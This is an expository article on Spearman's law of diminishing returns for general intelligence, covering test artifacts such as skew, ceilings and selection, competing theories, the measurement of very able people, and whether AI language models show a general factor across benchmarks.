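Making tests harder can introduce a different problem. Hernández-Orallo warns that a question may be hard because it calls for specialist knowledge. A number series based on the Fibonacci sequence, for example, mostly tests whether people have met the sequence before. Such questions could lower the correlations between test scores among able people because those people have studied different things.

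### Skewed scores

Easy tests can make g look stronger at the top, contrary to what the points above suggest. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, created artificial data with skewed scores and analysed them with the traditional method of comparing ability groups. Positive skew, with a long tail of high scores, made g look weaker at the top, as Spearman's law predicts, while negative skew, with a long tail of low scores, produced the reverse. Easy tests usually have negative skew, because most people score well and a few score badly.

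The skew needed to produce these patterns was small enough that most researchers would have ignored it. Murray and colleagues broadly replicated the results with real scores from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, where support for Spearman's law depended on the skew of the tests. They concluded that the traditional method cannot distinguish a real change in the structure of ability from an artifact of the tests, and most of the evidence for Spearman's law comes from that method.

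The likely explanation is that skew changes how much of the variance in high scorers' results g leaves unexplained. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) reports that Murray and colleagues found that this unexplained variance grew with g in the positively skewed batteries. A long upper tail spreads out high scorers' results on each test separately, so g accounts for a smaller share of the differences among them. A compressed upper end reduces that spread, so g accounts for a larger share.

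An easy test can therefore distort the comparison in either direction. Chance accounts for more of the differences among top scorers, which lowers the correlations between tests, as in the example of the two 20-question tests. But the compressed scale also shrinks real differences in specific abilities, which can make g look stronger. The net effect depends on the number of questions and their range of difficulty. Because a ceiling could hide a real weakening of g, a study that finds g weakening shouldn't be dismissed just because its tests had a ceiling.

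Murray and colleagues also applied the newer criteria for Spearman's law to the skewed artificial data. The unexplained variance changed with g, but they report no sign of curved loadings or a skewed g. Sorjonen and Melin, describing the same study, say curved loadings did appear in the negatively skewed batteries. On either account, skewed tests alone can satisfy at least one of the newer criteria.

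Skewed tests, ceilings and selection are less likely to produce every sign of Spearman's law at once than to produce just one. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest that a ceiling gives both the tests and the estimated g a long lower tail, and reduces the unexplained variance among able people. The skewed g would support Spearman's law, but the law predicts more unexplained variance among able people, not less. A study that finds both a g with a long lower tail and more unexplained variance among able people is therefore hard to explain by a ceiling alone, though it may have another flaw.

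### The same skew from different sources

A long lower tail can also come from how the people tested were selected. If an army rejects the weakest applicants, or the strongest go elsewhere, the recruits' scores may be skewed even on a balanced test. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports a simulation study of whether a modern statistical method can tell these cases apart.

The researchers created three sets of artificial scores on four tests, with correlations similar to those in a real data set:

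- **A real effect.** In a sample of 10,000, loadings fell and unexplained variance rose as g increased.
- **Easy questions.** For 11,338 people, the researchers stretched the lower half of each test's scale and compressed the upper half. The abilities underneath did not change in structure. This simulates the bent scale of an easy test without any added luck.
- **Selected people.** From 17,000 simulated people, the researchers kept the 12,218 whose overall scores fell below a cut-off. This removed the upper tail but again left the structure alone.

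The last two sets had nearly the same skew, about −0.3. The real data had a similar skew and came from 11,335 recruits to military schools, who took tests of analogies, syllogisms, memory for shapes and verbal memory.

The researchers fitted a model in which the loading and the unexplained part of each test could rise or fall with a person's overall score. The table gives the average coefficients for the four tests. Spearman's law predicts that the first column will be negative and the second positive.

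| Data | Change in loading | Change in unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated real effect | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Simulated easy questions | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Simulated selection | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Simulated selection, normalised | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| Recruits, number of correct answers | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Recruits, normalised | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Recruits, item response scores | −0.02 | −0.08 |

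The method distinguished easy questions from a real effect only because it let both the loadings and the unexplained part change. When the researchers let the loadings change but held the unexplained part constant, the easy-question data gave an average coefficient of −0.03, about the same as the real effect did. An analyst who used only that simpler model would have wrongly concluded that the easy-question data showed Spearman's law.

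The fourth row is the most troubling. Researchers often correct skew by normalising scores, which means converting their ranks to a normal distribution, as Arden and Plomin did with their British twins' scores. This works if the questions caused the skew, but if the selection of people caused it, the scale was already sound and normalising distorts it. In the simulation, this distortion produced a stronger appearance of Spearman's law than the real effect did. A test designer who adds hard questions until a selected group's scores look normal would create the same false appearance.

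Selection could therefore have skewed Arden and Plomin's results, but the questions could not have. Since they found little evidence for Spearman's law, a false positive caused by selection is not much of a concern. It would matter more for a positive result from students or military recruits.

The recruits' own results are ambiguous. When the researchers counted correct answers, the unexplained part fell sharply as overall score rose, as it did in the easy-question simulation. The tests were easy for this group, since only 15% of the questions had a solve rate below 40%. After normalisation, a weak version of Spearman's pattern appeared, which could reflect a real effect or selection. With item response scores, which take each question's difficulty into account, the unexplained part again fell as overall score rose. The two-parameter model behind those scores does not account for guessing,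 though each question had five options. The researchers removed 164 suspected guessers, but others may have remained.

### Bad days and low motivation

Some people do badly on a test because they are ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. These problems usually affect all the tests a person takes in a session, so they increase the correlations between the tests. They also push people into the low-scoring group. Sorjonen and Melin simulated these effects.

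They gave 10,000 imaginary people a true g and true scores on 15 tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They also gave each person a disturbance score between 0 and 1 and multiplied all of that person's test scores by it. Someone with true scores of 100 and 120 would get 90 and 108 with a disturbance score of 0.9, and 60 and 72 with a disturbance score of 0.6. The true relation between g and the tests was a straight line throughout.

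The researchers used one test to divide people into overlapping ability groups and calculated the first-component share of the other 14 tests in each group. The share was lower in the more able groups only when disturbance was present, whether or not the disturbance scores were skewed. High-scoring groups contain few people with a serious handicap, while handicaps vary widely in low-scoring groups, and this variation moves all their scores up or down together.

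Sorjonen and Melin ran 1,000 simulations for each type of disturbance and found that the three newer criteria gave better protection against false positives. When the disturbance was symmetrical or had a long tail of mildly affected people, g always had the wrong skew, so no simulation met all the criteria. But when most people were close to their true level and a few were far below it, 81% of the simulations met them all.

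That last case sounds realistic, but the simulated disturbance was strong. The typical person kept about 93% of their true score, and one in a hundred lost more than 40%. Disturbance alone gave the scores a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with 15 for the true scores. Disturbance should affect scores much less when a battery is given under good conditions. Sorjonen and Melin argue only that disturbance could have contributed to some of the positive findings.

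### What the newer methods can rule out

| Alternative explanation | Best protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Able people in the sample vary less in g | Groups with equal spread, or one curve for the whole sample | Results depend on how researchers match the groups |
| The questions compress or stretch the scale | Item response scores, and a model in which unexplained variance can change along with loadings | Estimates of ability are less precise where a test has few suitable questions |
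| The sample leaves out some kinds of people | Representative standardisation samples | Few people at the extremes |
| Illness or low motivation affects some people | Good testing conditions and repeated sessions | A single session cannot separate a handicap from low ability |

*General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, the most careful recent study, has several of these protections. It used representative samples from 20 German test standardisations and let the slope of each test change gradually with g. Range restriction and an unusual group of volunteers are unlikely to explain its pooled quadratic loading of −0.046, but a nonlinear test scale is harder to rule out.

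A moderate bend in the test's scale would be enough to produce the pooled estimate of −0.046. Suppose a person's score on an even scale, T, is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the test reports T + c(T² − 1). The skew of the reported scores is then about 6c. If T has a loading of 0.7 on g, the quadratic loading is 0.7² × c, or 0.49c. A quadratic loading of −0.046 therefore requires a c of about −0.094, which gives the test a skew of about −0.56. With the milder skew of −0.3 seen among the military recruits, the same calculation gives a quadratic loading of about −0.025, roughly half the pooled estimate.

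Such a bend would shrink the unexplained variance along with the slope. The fall in g's share from 58% at 1.5 standard deviations below the mean to 38% at 1.5 above it assumes that the unexplained variance stays the same. If the curve comes entirely from a bent scale, the unexplained variance falls from about 0.73 to 0.33, and g's share is 49% at both points. A flattening slope is therefore good evidence of a weaker g only when the unexplained variance does not shrink in step with it.

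Tucker-Drob's results are harder to attribute to the scale, because he used item response scores and still found large falls in g's share. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* also reports mostly positive results. The evidence makes it more likely than not that g weakens somewhat across the ordinary range of ability. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a modest distortion of the scale could account for a good part of the 20-point fall implied by the German data.

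No statistical correction fully deals with disturbance, partly because disturbance is not always an artefact. Sorjonen and Melin note that the handicap could be a lasting weakness in some general mental process that holds back everything a person does. In that case, the simulation would describe a real cause of Spearman's pattern. Testing the same people on several days would help distinguish a bad day from a lasting weakness, because only the effects of a bad day would average out.

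## Theories of why the general factor would weaken

One explanation for a weaker g at high ability is a general weakness that holds back everything a person does, a possibility that Sorjonen and Melin leave open. Other theories start from how people use their ability, or explain g without any general ability. These theories lead to different predictions for ability levels above the ones researchers have studied.

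### Mental energy with diminishing returns

Spearman thought of g as a fund of mental energy that people can apply to any task, alongside a separate talent for each kind of task. *Science*, a Time article on his tests of about 1,200 people, gives the example of poker, where a player's skill depends on this energy plus a special talent for the game. Under the law of diminishing returns, each extra unit of energy improves performance less than the one before, so differences in energy should matter less among people who have plenty of it.

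This argument works only if the returns on talent do not diminish too. Suppose one group averages 4 units of energy and another averages 16, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. If a score is √energy + talent, and talent has a standard deviation of 0.5, energy explains about 50% of the variance in scores in the first group and 20% in the second. But if the score is √(energy + talent), and talent also has a standard deviation of 2, energy explains about half of the variance in both groups. The comparison with steam engines gives no reason to prefer the first formula.

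*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) credits the psychologist Douglas Detterman with showing that the law does not explain ability differentiation. It adds that researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size as the source of g, but that none is generally accepted as its single cause.

### Deficits and bottlenecks

Detterman's own explanation is based on deficits at the low end of the ability range. A deficit in a central process limits performance on every task, so a person with one does about equally badly on all of them. Suppose someone's verbal skills could earn 14 points and their spatial skills 10. If a weak central process caps every score at 8, they get 8 on both tests. If the cap is 16, they get 14 and 10, and their scores show the difference between their skills. *Binet's Error* describes a related theory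 in which the central limit is processing speed, which constrains two specialised processors.

If deficits cause the pattern, g should weaken mainly in the lower part of the range and then level off. Detterman and Daniel's uncorrected correlations fit this well, since they dropped most between the two lowest groups. The quadratic curves in later studies can't show whether g levels off, because a quadratic curve bends at the same rate everywhere.

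Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, replaces the single central process with several executive processes that keep attention on a task and protect information from distraction. Many different tests require these processes, while verbal or spatial processes matter mostly for tests with that content (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). No single process has to be involved in every test, and the theory treats g as a summary of performance, like an economic index.

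The executive processes act as a bottleneck because strength in a specific process cannot make up for a failure in the shared ones. In the version that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* simulates,

chance of success = chance that the shared part succeeds × chance that the specific part succeeds

and each chance follows an item response curve. (Accounts differ on whether one strong executive process can offset another weak one. This version adds them together, but *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes a theory in which they cannot compensate for each other.)

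The next table applies the formula to three groups that differ only in the shared part. In every group, the specific part of a question succeeds 80% of the time on average. The middle columns give the expected results for 100 questions.

| Group | Shared part succeeds | Correct answers | Only shared part fails | Both parts fail | Only specific part fails | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
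| Low ability | 50% | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 70% | 56 | 24 | 6 | 14 | 0.56 |
| High ability | 90% | 72 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 0.44 |

In the low group, the shared part fails in 50 of the 60 wrong answers. In the high group, it fails in 10 of the 28, and the specific part fails in 20. Tests in different subjects have only the shared part in common, so they correlate less in the high group.

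For the correlations, suppose that people's success rates on each part vary independently, with a standard deviation d of 0.1 in every group, and that the tests are long enough for luck to average out. If s is the average success rate on the shared part and v the average on the specific part, two tests correlate at

v² / (v² + s² + d²)

With eight tests, the first component's share of the variance falls from 75% in the low group to 51% in the high group. Range restriction does not contribute to this drop, because the spread is the same in every group. If the two parts were added instead of multiplied, the correlation would be 0.50 in every group.

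The correlation falls more steeply if the groups have the same spread of executive ability, rather than the same spread of success rates, because the item response curve is flatter near the top. With a slope of 1 and people 0.4 units above or below their group's average, the correlation drops from 0.71 to about 0.10. But if the test designer makes the shared part hard enough that the able group also succeeds only half the time, the correlation returns to 0.71. On this theory, as on Fogarty and Stankov's, g is weak among able people only when the tests are easy for them.

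The best evidence for the bottleneck comes from research on working memory, which people use to hold information in mind while doing something else. Kovacs, Molenaar and Conway (2019), in *The domain specificity of working memory is a matter of ability*, analysed data from 5,316 people who did three such tasks. In one, they memorised letters while checking whether simple equations were correct. The link between each task and general working memory capacity was weaker among people with higher capacity. The model let the unexplained variance change, so an uneven test scale is a less likely explanation.

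In a second study, Kovacs and colleagues found that working memory was more general among people with weaker fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). They found no such effect for simple memory tasks without a distraction, and neither knowledge nor spatial ability significantly affected how general working memory was. The theory predicts this pattern because fluid reasoning depends most on executive processes, and simple memory tasks depend on them less.

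Other results fit the theory less well. In the simulation in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, three executive processes each contributed separately to g and together explained 48% of its variance. But when the researchers reanalysed three real data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, only one of the three executive measures contributed separately. They attribute this mainly to the methods of the original studies, but the theory still lacks a well-supported list of the processes that form the bottleneck.

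Bardach and colleagues' results for US schoolchildren provide a further test of the bottleneck explanation, though the study was not designed for it. If success requires both shared processes and a specific skill, the skill should help more when a child's shared processes are strong, and the interaction between g and the skill should be positive. It was significantly negative in 23 of 34 cases and positive in only six, so specific skills usually mattered less for children with a higher g. A compressed test scale could also produce negative interactions, so this is evidence against the bottleneck explanation but does not rule it out.

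### Investing ability in chosen fields

*Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* offers another interpretation of Spearman's law, that greater mental power lets people invest in different kinds of learning. The idea of investment comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who theorized that people apply their fluid reasoning to particular fields, depending on their interests and surroundings, and so gradually build knowledge and skill.

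Cattell's investment theory mainly concerns age, and it predicts a weaker g at high ability only if able people have more ability to invest or spread it more unevenly. For example, if two able people each have 10 units to invest in mathematics and languages, and one splits them 8 to 2 and the other 2 to 8, each has a gap of 6 between the two fields. Two people with 4 units who split them in the same proportions have gaps of only 2.4. In this case, investment should increase the variance that g leaves unexplained among able people.

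Bardach and colleagues tested the theory by checking whether factors specific to each subject became more important as children went through school. The loading of mathematics scores on a separate mathematics factor rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade. The equivalent loading for reading rose similarly, to 0.40. Loadings on g showed no consistent trend, and the loading for mathematics fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

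Investment should produce the growth seen in specific mathematics and reading skills. But the largest rise, from 0.08 to 0.54, was for repeating numbers backwards, which children rarely practise for its own sake. Part of the rise probably has another cause, such as the maturing of working memory or changes in how well the test suits each age.

### Overlapping processes and mutual help

Thomson's sampling theory holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of small mental processes, which he called "bonds". *A gaggle of g's* traces the theory to dice experiments in 1916. If there are 1,000 independent, equally important bonds and each test uses a random 500, two tests share 250 on average and correlate at 0.5. If each test uses only 300, they share 90 on average and correlate at 0.3.

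Under sampling theory, g would be weaker among able people only if they used fewer or more specialised bonds for each test. Overlap alone would not weaken it, because the bonds add up in the same way for everyone. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested something similar about age, with young children using a small set of basic processes for many tasks and older children also having specialised ones. Van der Maas and colleagues think sampling is probably the only theory that straightforwardly explains differentiation, though they were discussing age.

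They also list three objections others have raised to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should sample few bonds. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the tasks are closely related. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, which is hard to explain if every ability draws on widely shared bonds.

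In the theory that van der Maas and colleagues propose, called mutualism, abilities correlate because they help one another develop. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability had its own limit, drawn independently of the others, and the abilities helped one another grow. When growth ends,

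ability = its own limit + 0.05 × the sum of the other 15 abilities

The average limit was 3, so the average ability is 3 / (1 − 15 × 0.05) = 12. Solving the equations for all 16 abilities gives a correlation of about 0.51 between any two, and a model with a single general factor fitted the simulated scores well. Without mutual help, the correlations would be zero.

In this final state, each ability is a weighted sum of all the limits, so g should be about equally strong at every level of ability, though differences between levels can appear during development. In the simulation, g first strengthened and then weakened, and it peaked later in the low-ability group. When the researchers raised the strength of mutual help from 0.05 to 0.065, g strengthened quickly and then stayed stable. Because the model can produce either result, it is hard to test by checking whether g weakens.

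*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) cites several studies that favoured mutualism over a general-ability theory, though van der Maas helped create mutualism. It also describes the evidence on whether g strengthens or weakens with age as ambiguous. According to Bardach and colleagues, mutualism predicts that loadings on g should rise in early development, but they found no such rise between kindergarten and fifth grade.

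### What would have to hold in AI models

Krakauer applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to AI. Most language models share the transformer architecture and are first trained to predict text. If these similarities cause the positive correlations among benchmark scores, AI models have something closer to a general ability in Spearman's sense. The correlations could also come from overlapping training data, or from newer models being better at everything. In that case, the general factor would be closer to a statistical summary.

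The general factor would weaken among the strongest models only if something also made their strengths diverge. Krakauer argues that this divergence began when developers moved away from a shared approach of training ever larger models and started to specialise, though his most recent group contains only four models. The table separates his arguments from analogies with the human theories.

| Theory | What would have to hold in AI models | Status |
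|---|---|---|
| Mental energy | Extra computing power brings smaller gains at the top, while specialised training keeps its effect | Analogy |
| Central deficit | Weak models lack a basic capacity that every benchmark needs, such as following instructions | Analogy |
| Process overlap | Tasks need shared skills, such as keeping track of many steps, and strong models rarely fail at them | Analogy |
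| Investment | Developers train their strongest models further in different fields | Krakauer argues that developers specialise; the link to Cattell is an analogy |
| Mutualism | Training on one skill makes others easier to learn, and the reverse | Analogy |
| Sampling | Benchmarks draw on overlapping skills or data, and strong models use more specialised ones | Krakauer argues for shared data as a possible common cause; the rest is an analogy |

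Specialised training weakens the general factor only if developers choose different fields. If they all concentrate on programming and their models improve equally, the correlations between test scores stay the same.

Researchers can test some of these mechanisms more directly in AI than in people. They could test for mutual help by training two copies of a model, adding programming data to only one, and comparing their progress in mathematics. They could test for a bottleneck by giving models tasks that require the same knowledge but different numbers of steps. If weak models fail mainly on the long versions and strong models fail mainly in particular subjects, the shared skill is limiting only the weak ones.

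The right response for evaluators also depends on why the general factor weakens. If the strongest models differ mainly because current tasks no longer challenge the skills they share, longer and more demanding tasks could make a single score informative again. If they differ because developers have trained them for different fields, evaluators would need a separate score for each field.

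## How tests for people lose precision at the top and how they were extended

Psychologists who test very able people have long needed harder questions, and they can use the item response curve to calculate how much precision a test loses without them. On this curve, the chance of answering a question correctly, P, rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), where a is the question's slope parameter.

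Suppose a test has n identical questions. A small gain in ability raises the expected number of correct answers at a rate of naP(1 − P) per unit. Luck also moves the score, as it does in n tosses of a biased coin, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). Dividing the luck by the rate converts points on the test into units of ability:

standard error = √(nP(1 − P)) / (naP(1 − P)) = 1 / √(na²P(1 − P))

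The quantity under the last root sign is the test information. It is the sum of each question's contribution, a²P(1 − P), even when the questions differ. The table gives results for 60 questions, each with a slope of 1.

| Chance of success on each question | Ability above the questions' difficulty | Expected wrong answers | Test information | Standard error | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
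| 50% | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0.26 | almost none |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 5% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.30 | 55% |

If one unit of ability equals 15 IQ points, these standard errors are about 4, 9 and 19 points. The 19-point figure is too low, because more than half of the people at that level get every question right, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on the estimate of their ability. The test would need over 1,500 questions of the same kind to measure people in the bottom row as precisely as 60 questions measure those in the top row.

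### Finding harder questions

One remedy for children is above-level testing, or giving them a test designed for older people. The best-known example is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers invited pupils who had scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests, mostly seventh and eighth graders, to take college entrance exams such as the SAT (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). The pupils' scores were spread out much like those of high school seniors.

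*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) gives cut-off scores for children who took the SAT by age 13, before its scale changed in the mid-1990s. On the mathematical section, which runs from 200 to 800, a score of 500 put a child in the top 1 in 200 and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. The corresponding verbal scores were 430 and 630. On each section, the two cut-offs were 200 points apart, although children at both levels would have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age. If they had first taken the SAT at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have reached the top of that test too.

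Above-level testing also has a ceiling. Lubinski and Benbow note that some of the most able children reached the SAT's ceiling before they were 13. Their scores are also harder to interpret than those of older students, since a 12-year-old who has already studied algebra has an advantage over an equally able one who hasn't. The method does not work for adults, because there is no older group whose tests they could take.

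For adults, publishers can write a harder form of the same test. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, has a standard form with 60 puzzles and an advanced form with a main set of 36 harder ones. If a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering each of 36 questions correctly, and each question has a slope of 1, the standard error is 0.33, about a quarter of the 1.30 in the bottom row of the table. The real gain is smaller because the puzzles vary in difficulty. A harder form is also less precise for people of average ability, and a test with only one kind of puzzle can't show whether someone is stronger in mathematics or in language.

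Adaptive testing adjusts the difficulty of the questions to each person. A computer starts with a question of medium difficulty, revises its estimate of the person's ability after each answer, and then picks the unused question that gives the most information at the new estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough. A standard error of 0.5 requires information of 4. With questions that have a slope of 1, that takes 16 questions if the person has a 50% chance of getting each one right, or 404 if the chance is 99%.

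The computer can no longer shorten the test once it runs out of hard questions. Someone whose ability is four units above the hardest question in the bank would need at least 227 questions to reach the same precision.

Very hard questions are hard to add to the bank because publishers have to try them out on people to estimate their difficulty. The same information formula applies with the roles of people and questions reversed: each person of known ability adds a²P(1 − P) to the precision of the difficulty estimate. If ordinary people have a 1% chance of solving a question, 1,000 of them provide about as much information as 40 people with a 50% chance. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses make ordinary people's results even less useful.

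### Scores beyond the people tested

A test may contain enough hard questions and still fail to separate able people because its published scale stops too soon. Scores on each part of a Wechsler test normally stop at 19, three standard deviations above the average, and the overall IQ stops at 160. Two children can both score 19 on a part even though one answered several more questions correctly. Extended norms count those extra answers. They raised the limits on the fourth edition of the Wechsler children's test to 28 for each part and 210 for the overall IQ. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, another intelligence test, has an extended IQ scale up to 225.

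Extended norms add no questions, so they cannot help with children who get full marks. They also assign IQs to scores that hardly anyone in the standardisation sample achieved. Suppose a publisher tests 2,200 children, 200 at each of 11 ages. If IQ is normally distributed, about three of them will have an IQ above 145, and the expected number above 160 is 0.07. To find 100 children with an IQ above 160, the publisher would have to test about 3.2 million.

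The publisher therefore fits a curve to the scores of more ordinary children and extends it upwards. A child with an IQ of 180 on such a scale answered more questions correctly than one with an IQ of 160, but no one has measured how rare either score is.

Lubinski and Benbow's figures for two groups of children, 320 from Stanley's study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, show the difficulty. All the children scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age on the mathematical or verbal section of the SAT, and Lubinski and Benbow estimated that essentially all of them had IQs of 160 or more. Under the normal distribution, only about 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ that high. If everyone in the top 1 in 10,000 does, there are at least three times as many such people as the normal distribution predicts. Either the actual distribution of IQs has a fatter upper tail than the normal curve,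 or one of the estimates is wrong.

### What differences within the top 1% predict

If above-level scores measure real differences among very able children, they should predict what those children go on to do. Lubinski and Benbow argue that checking this fairly requires a test with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, achievements rare enough to distinguish among successful people, and enough years for people to become experts. They blame studies without these features for the idea of an ability threshold, above which more ability makes no difference.

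Their main evidence comes from more than 2,300 people whose SAT scores by age 13 put them in the top 1%. The researchers divided them into four equal groups by total score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. People in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published scientific or literary work, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of incomes. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population.

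The children in the top 1 in 10,000 did better still. About three decades later, 44% of those in Stanley's study and 37% of those in the Duke group had a doctorate, compared with under 2% of the general population. In Stanley's study 15% held a patent, and in the Duke group 9% did, compared with about 1% of the general population.

These results show that high SAT scores at 13 help predict later achievement, but they are weaker evidence about why. Lubinski and colleagues report that children who scored above the high-school average were invited to special summer courses, so the highest scorers also had better opportunities. Lubinski and Benbow note that similar differences remained when researchers controlled for level of education and the standing of the university attended. Access to good universities is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but encouragement or early teaching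 could also have contributed.

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reach a similar view of the threshold idea from research on creativity. Several of the studies that found a threshold had small samples, the level of the threshold varied, and larger studies and reviews have not found one.

### Mathematical and verbal tilt

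The total SAT score is a good measure of g. According to *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, it correlated at 0.82 with a g factor from a US military test battery among 917 people. The difference between a person's math score (M) and verbal score (V), called ability tilt, measures something other than g. The covariance of M + V with M − V is the variance of M minus the variance of V, so tilt is uncorrelated with the total when the two variances are equal.

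Tucker-Drob cites a 25-year study of people in the top 1%, in which tilt predicted whether they succeeded in science or in literature. The study, *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007), followed 2,409 people and found that those with higher total scores also tended to have more creative accomplishments.

Spatial ability adds to these predictions. In the late 1970s, researchers gave spatial tests designed for high-school seniors to 563 participants in Stanley's study. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow sort these people into four categories: arts, humanities, law and social science; biology and medicine; other science and technology; and patents. SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variance in which category people belonged to, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. That is impressive for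 tests taken 35 years earlier, but 82% of the variance remains unexplained, and the smallest category had only 27 people.

Selecting people for extreme scores on one ability produces uneven profiles even if g is as strong among them as among everyone else, so such profiles are not enough to show that g is weaker at the top. Lubinski and Benbow point out that some children in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics had verbal scores only around the cut-off for the top 1%. Selection alone would produce this gap. The top 1 in 10,000 begins 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. If mathematical and verbal scores correlate at 0.63 throughout the population, children at that point in mathematics will have verbal scores averaging 0.63 × 3.72 = 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the cut-off for the top 1%.

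Tilt also matters outside the top 1%. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reviews studies of a representative sample of young Americans. Mathematical tilt predicted degrees and jobs in science and technology, and verbal tilt predicted those in the humanities, with an average standardised effect of about 0.35. If Spearman's law is right, such effects should be larger among more able people, but Coyle lists this as a question for future research.

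### Whether g predicts less at high ability

Researchers have also often inferred from Spearman's law that g should predict achievement best among less able people, and that narrower abilities should matter more among the able. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* examined this for reading, using US schoolchildren from the standardisation samples of the third and fourth editions of the Woodcock-Johnson. The researchers divided the children into the bottom quarter, middle half and top quarter of ability, using separate tests that they left out of the main analysis.

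They then split the explained variance in reading scores into a part due to g and a part due to seven narrower abilities. The table shows the part due to g for basic reading skills, such as recognising words.

| Sample | Low ability | Average | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third edition, grades 1–5 | 51% | 11% | 17% |
| Third edition, grades 6–12 | 41% | 13% | 27% |
| Fourth edition, grades 1–5 | 42% | 20% | 30% |
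| Fourth edition, grades 6–12 | 37% | 17% | 26% |

As predicted, g's share was largest in the low group. But it was larger in the high group than in the average group in every sample, and the same was true for reading comprehension. Range restriction probably explains at least part of this, since IQ scores in the average group had a standard deviation of only 6 to 7 points, compared with 8 to 10 in the other two groups.

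The low and high groups in the third-edition samples are easier to compare because their IQs were about equally spread, and g still had a clearly larger share in the low group. But the narrower abilities were not more useful in absolute terms in the high group. In the youngest third-edition sample, their combined effect on basic reading was 0.34 in the low group and 0.29 in the high group, while the effect of g fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The high group started at an IQ of only about 110, so these results provide little evidence about exceptional ability.

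Evidence from other subjects is mixed. The same article describes a study of the US medical college admission test in which g predicted grades better in the less able group, as expected, but the narrower scores also predicted grades better in that group. In a German study, narrower abilities improved the prediction of school grades considerably among high-IQ students and very little among the rest.

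A study of the SAT contradicts the prediction. Coyle, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *SAT Predicts GPA Better for High Ability Subjects*, divided people from a US national survey into high and low groups by their g scores on the military test battery. The SAT correlated more strongly with college grades in the high-ability group, but its correlation with g was the same in both groups. The equal correlation with g is more direct evidence against Spearman's law, because a test can also predict grades through abilities other than g. In an earlier study by Coyle and a colleague, the part of the SAT score unrelated to g predicted college grades almost as well as g did.

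A larger analysis suggests that the SAT's predictive power changes little with ability. Coyle's *Relations among General Intelligence (g), Aptitude Tests, and GPA* used data on 1,950 people from a national survey and 160,670 from a study by the College Board, which runs the SAT. The relations among g, test scores and grades were almost perfectly linear. Allowing for curves explained less than 1% of additional variance on average.

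The same straight line can relate SAT scores to grades in both groups, but with different correlations, if the groups' SAT scores differ in spread. If the correlation is 0.45 in one group, it will be about 0.60 in a group whose SAT scores have one and a half times the spread, given the same line and the same scatter around it. The SAT may simply have separated the able students better. It is designed for college applicants, and a test that is too hard for someone gives as little information about them as one that is too easy.

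## Whether AI models share a general factor and whether it is weakening

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then doing the same calculations as for people. But the samples are stranger than human ones. One dataset can include models released six years apart, models that differ a thousandfold in size, and several versions of the same model. All of this affects how strong the factor looks.

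### How strong the factor is

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early analysis of 29 language models' results on 27 tasks, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) settled on three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and concluded that the abilities of language models are not monolithic.

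Their data still contain a strong general dimension. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so the first component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as in many models of human intelligence. The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly, and it was based on only 29 AI models.

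They also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50), which suggests that developers can improve one ability while weakening another.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They expected to find four narrower factors beneath the general one, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

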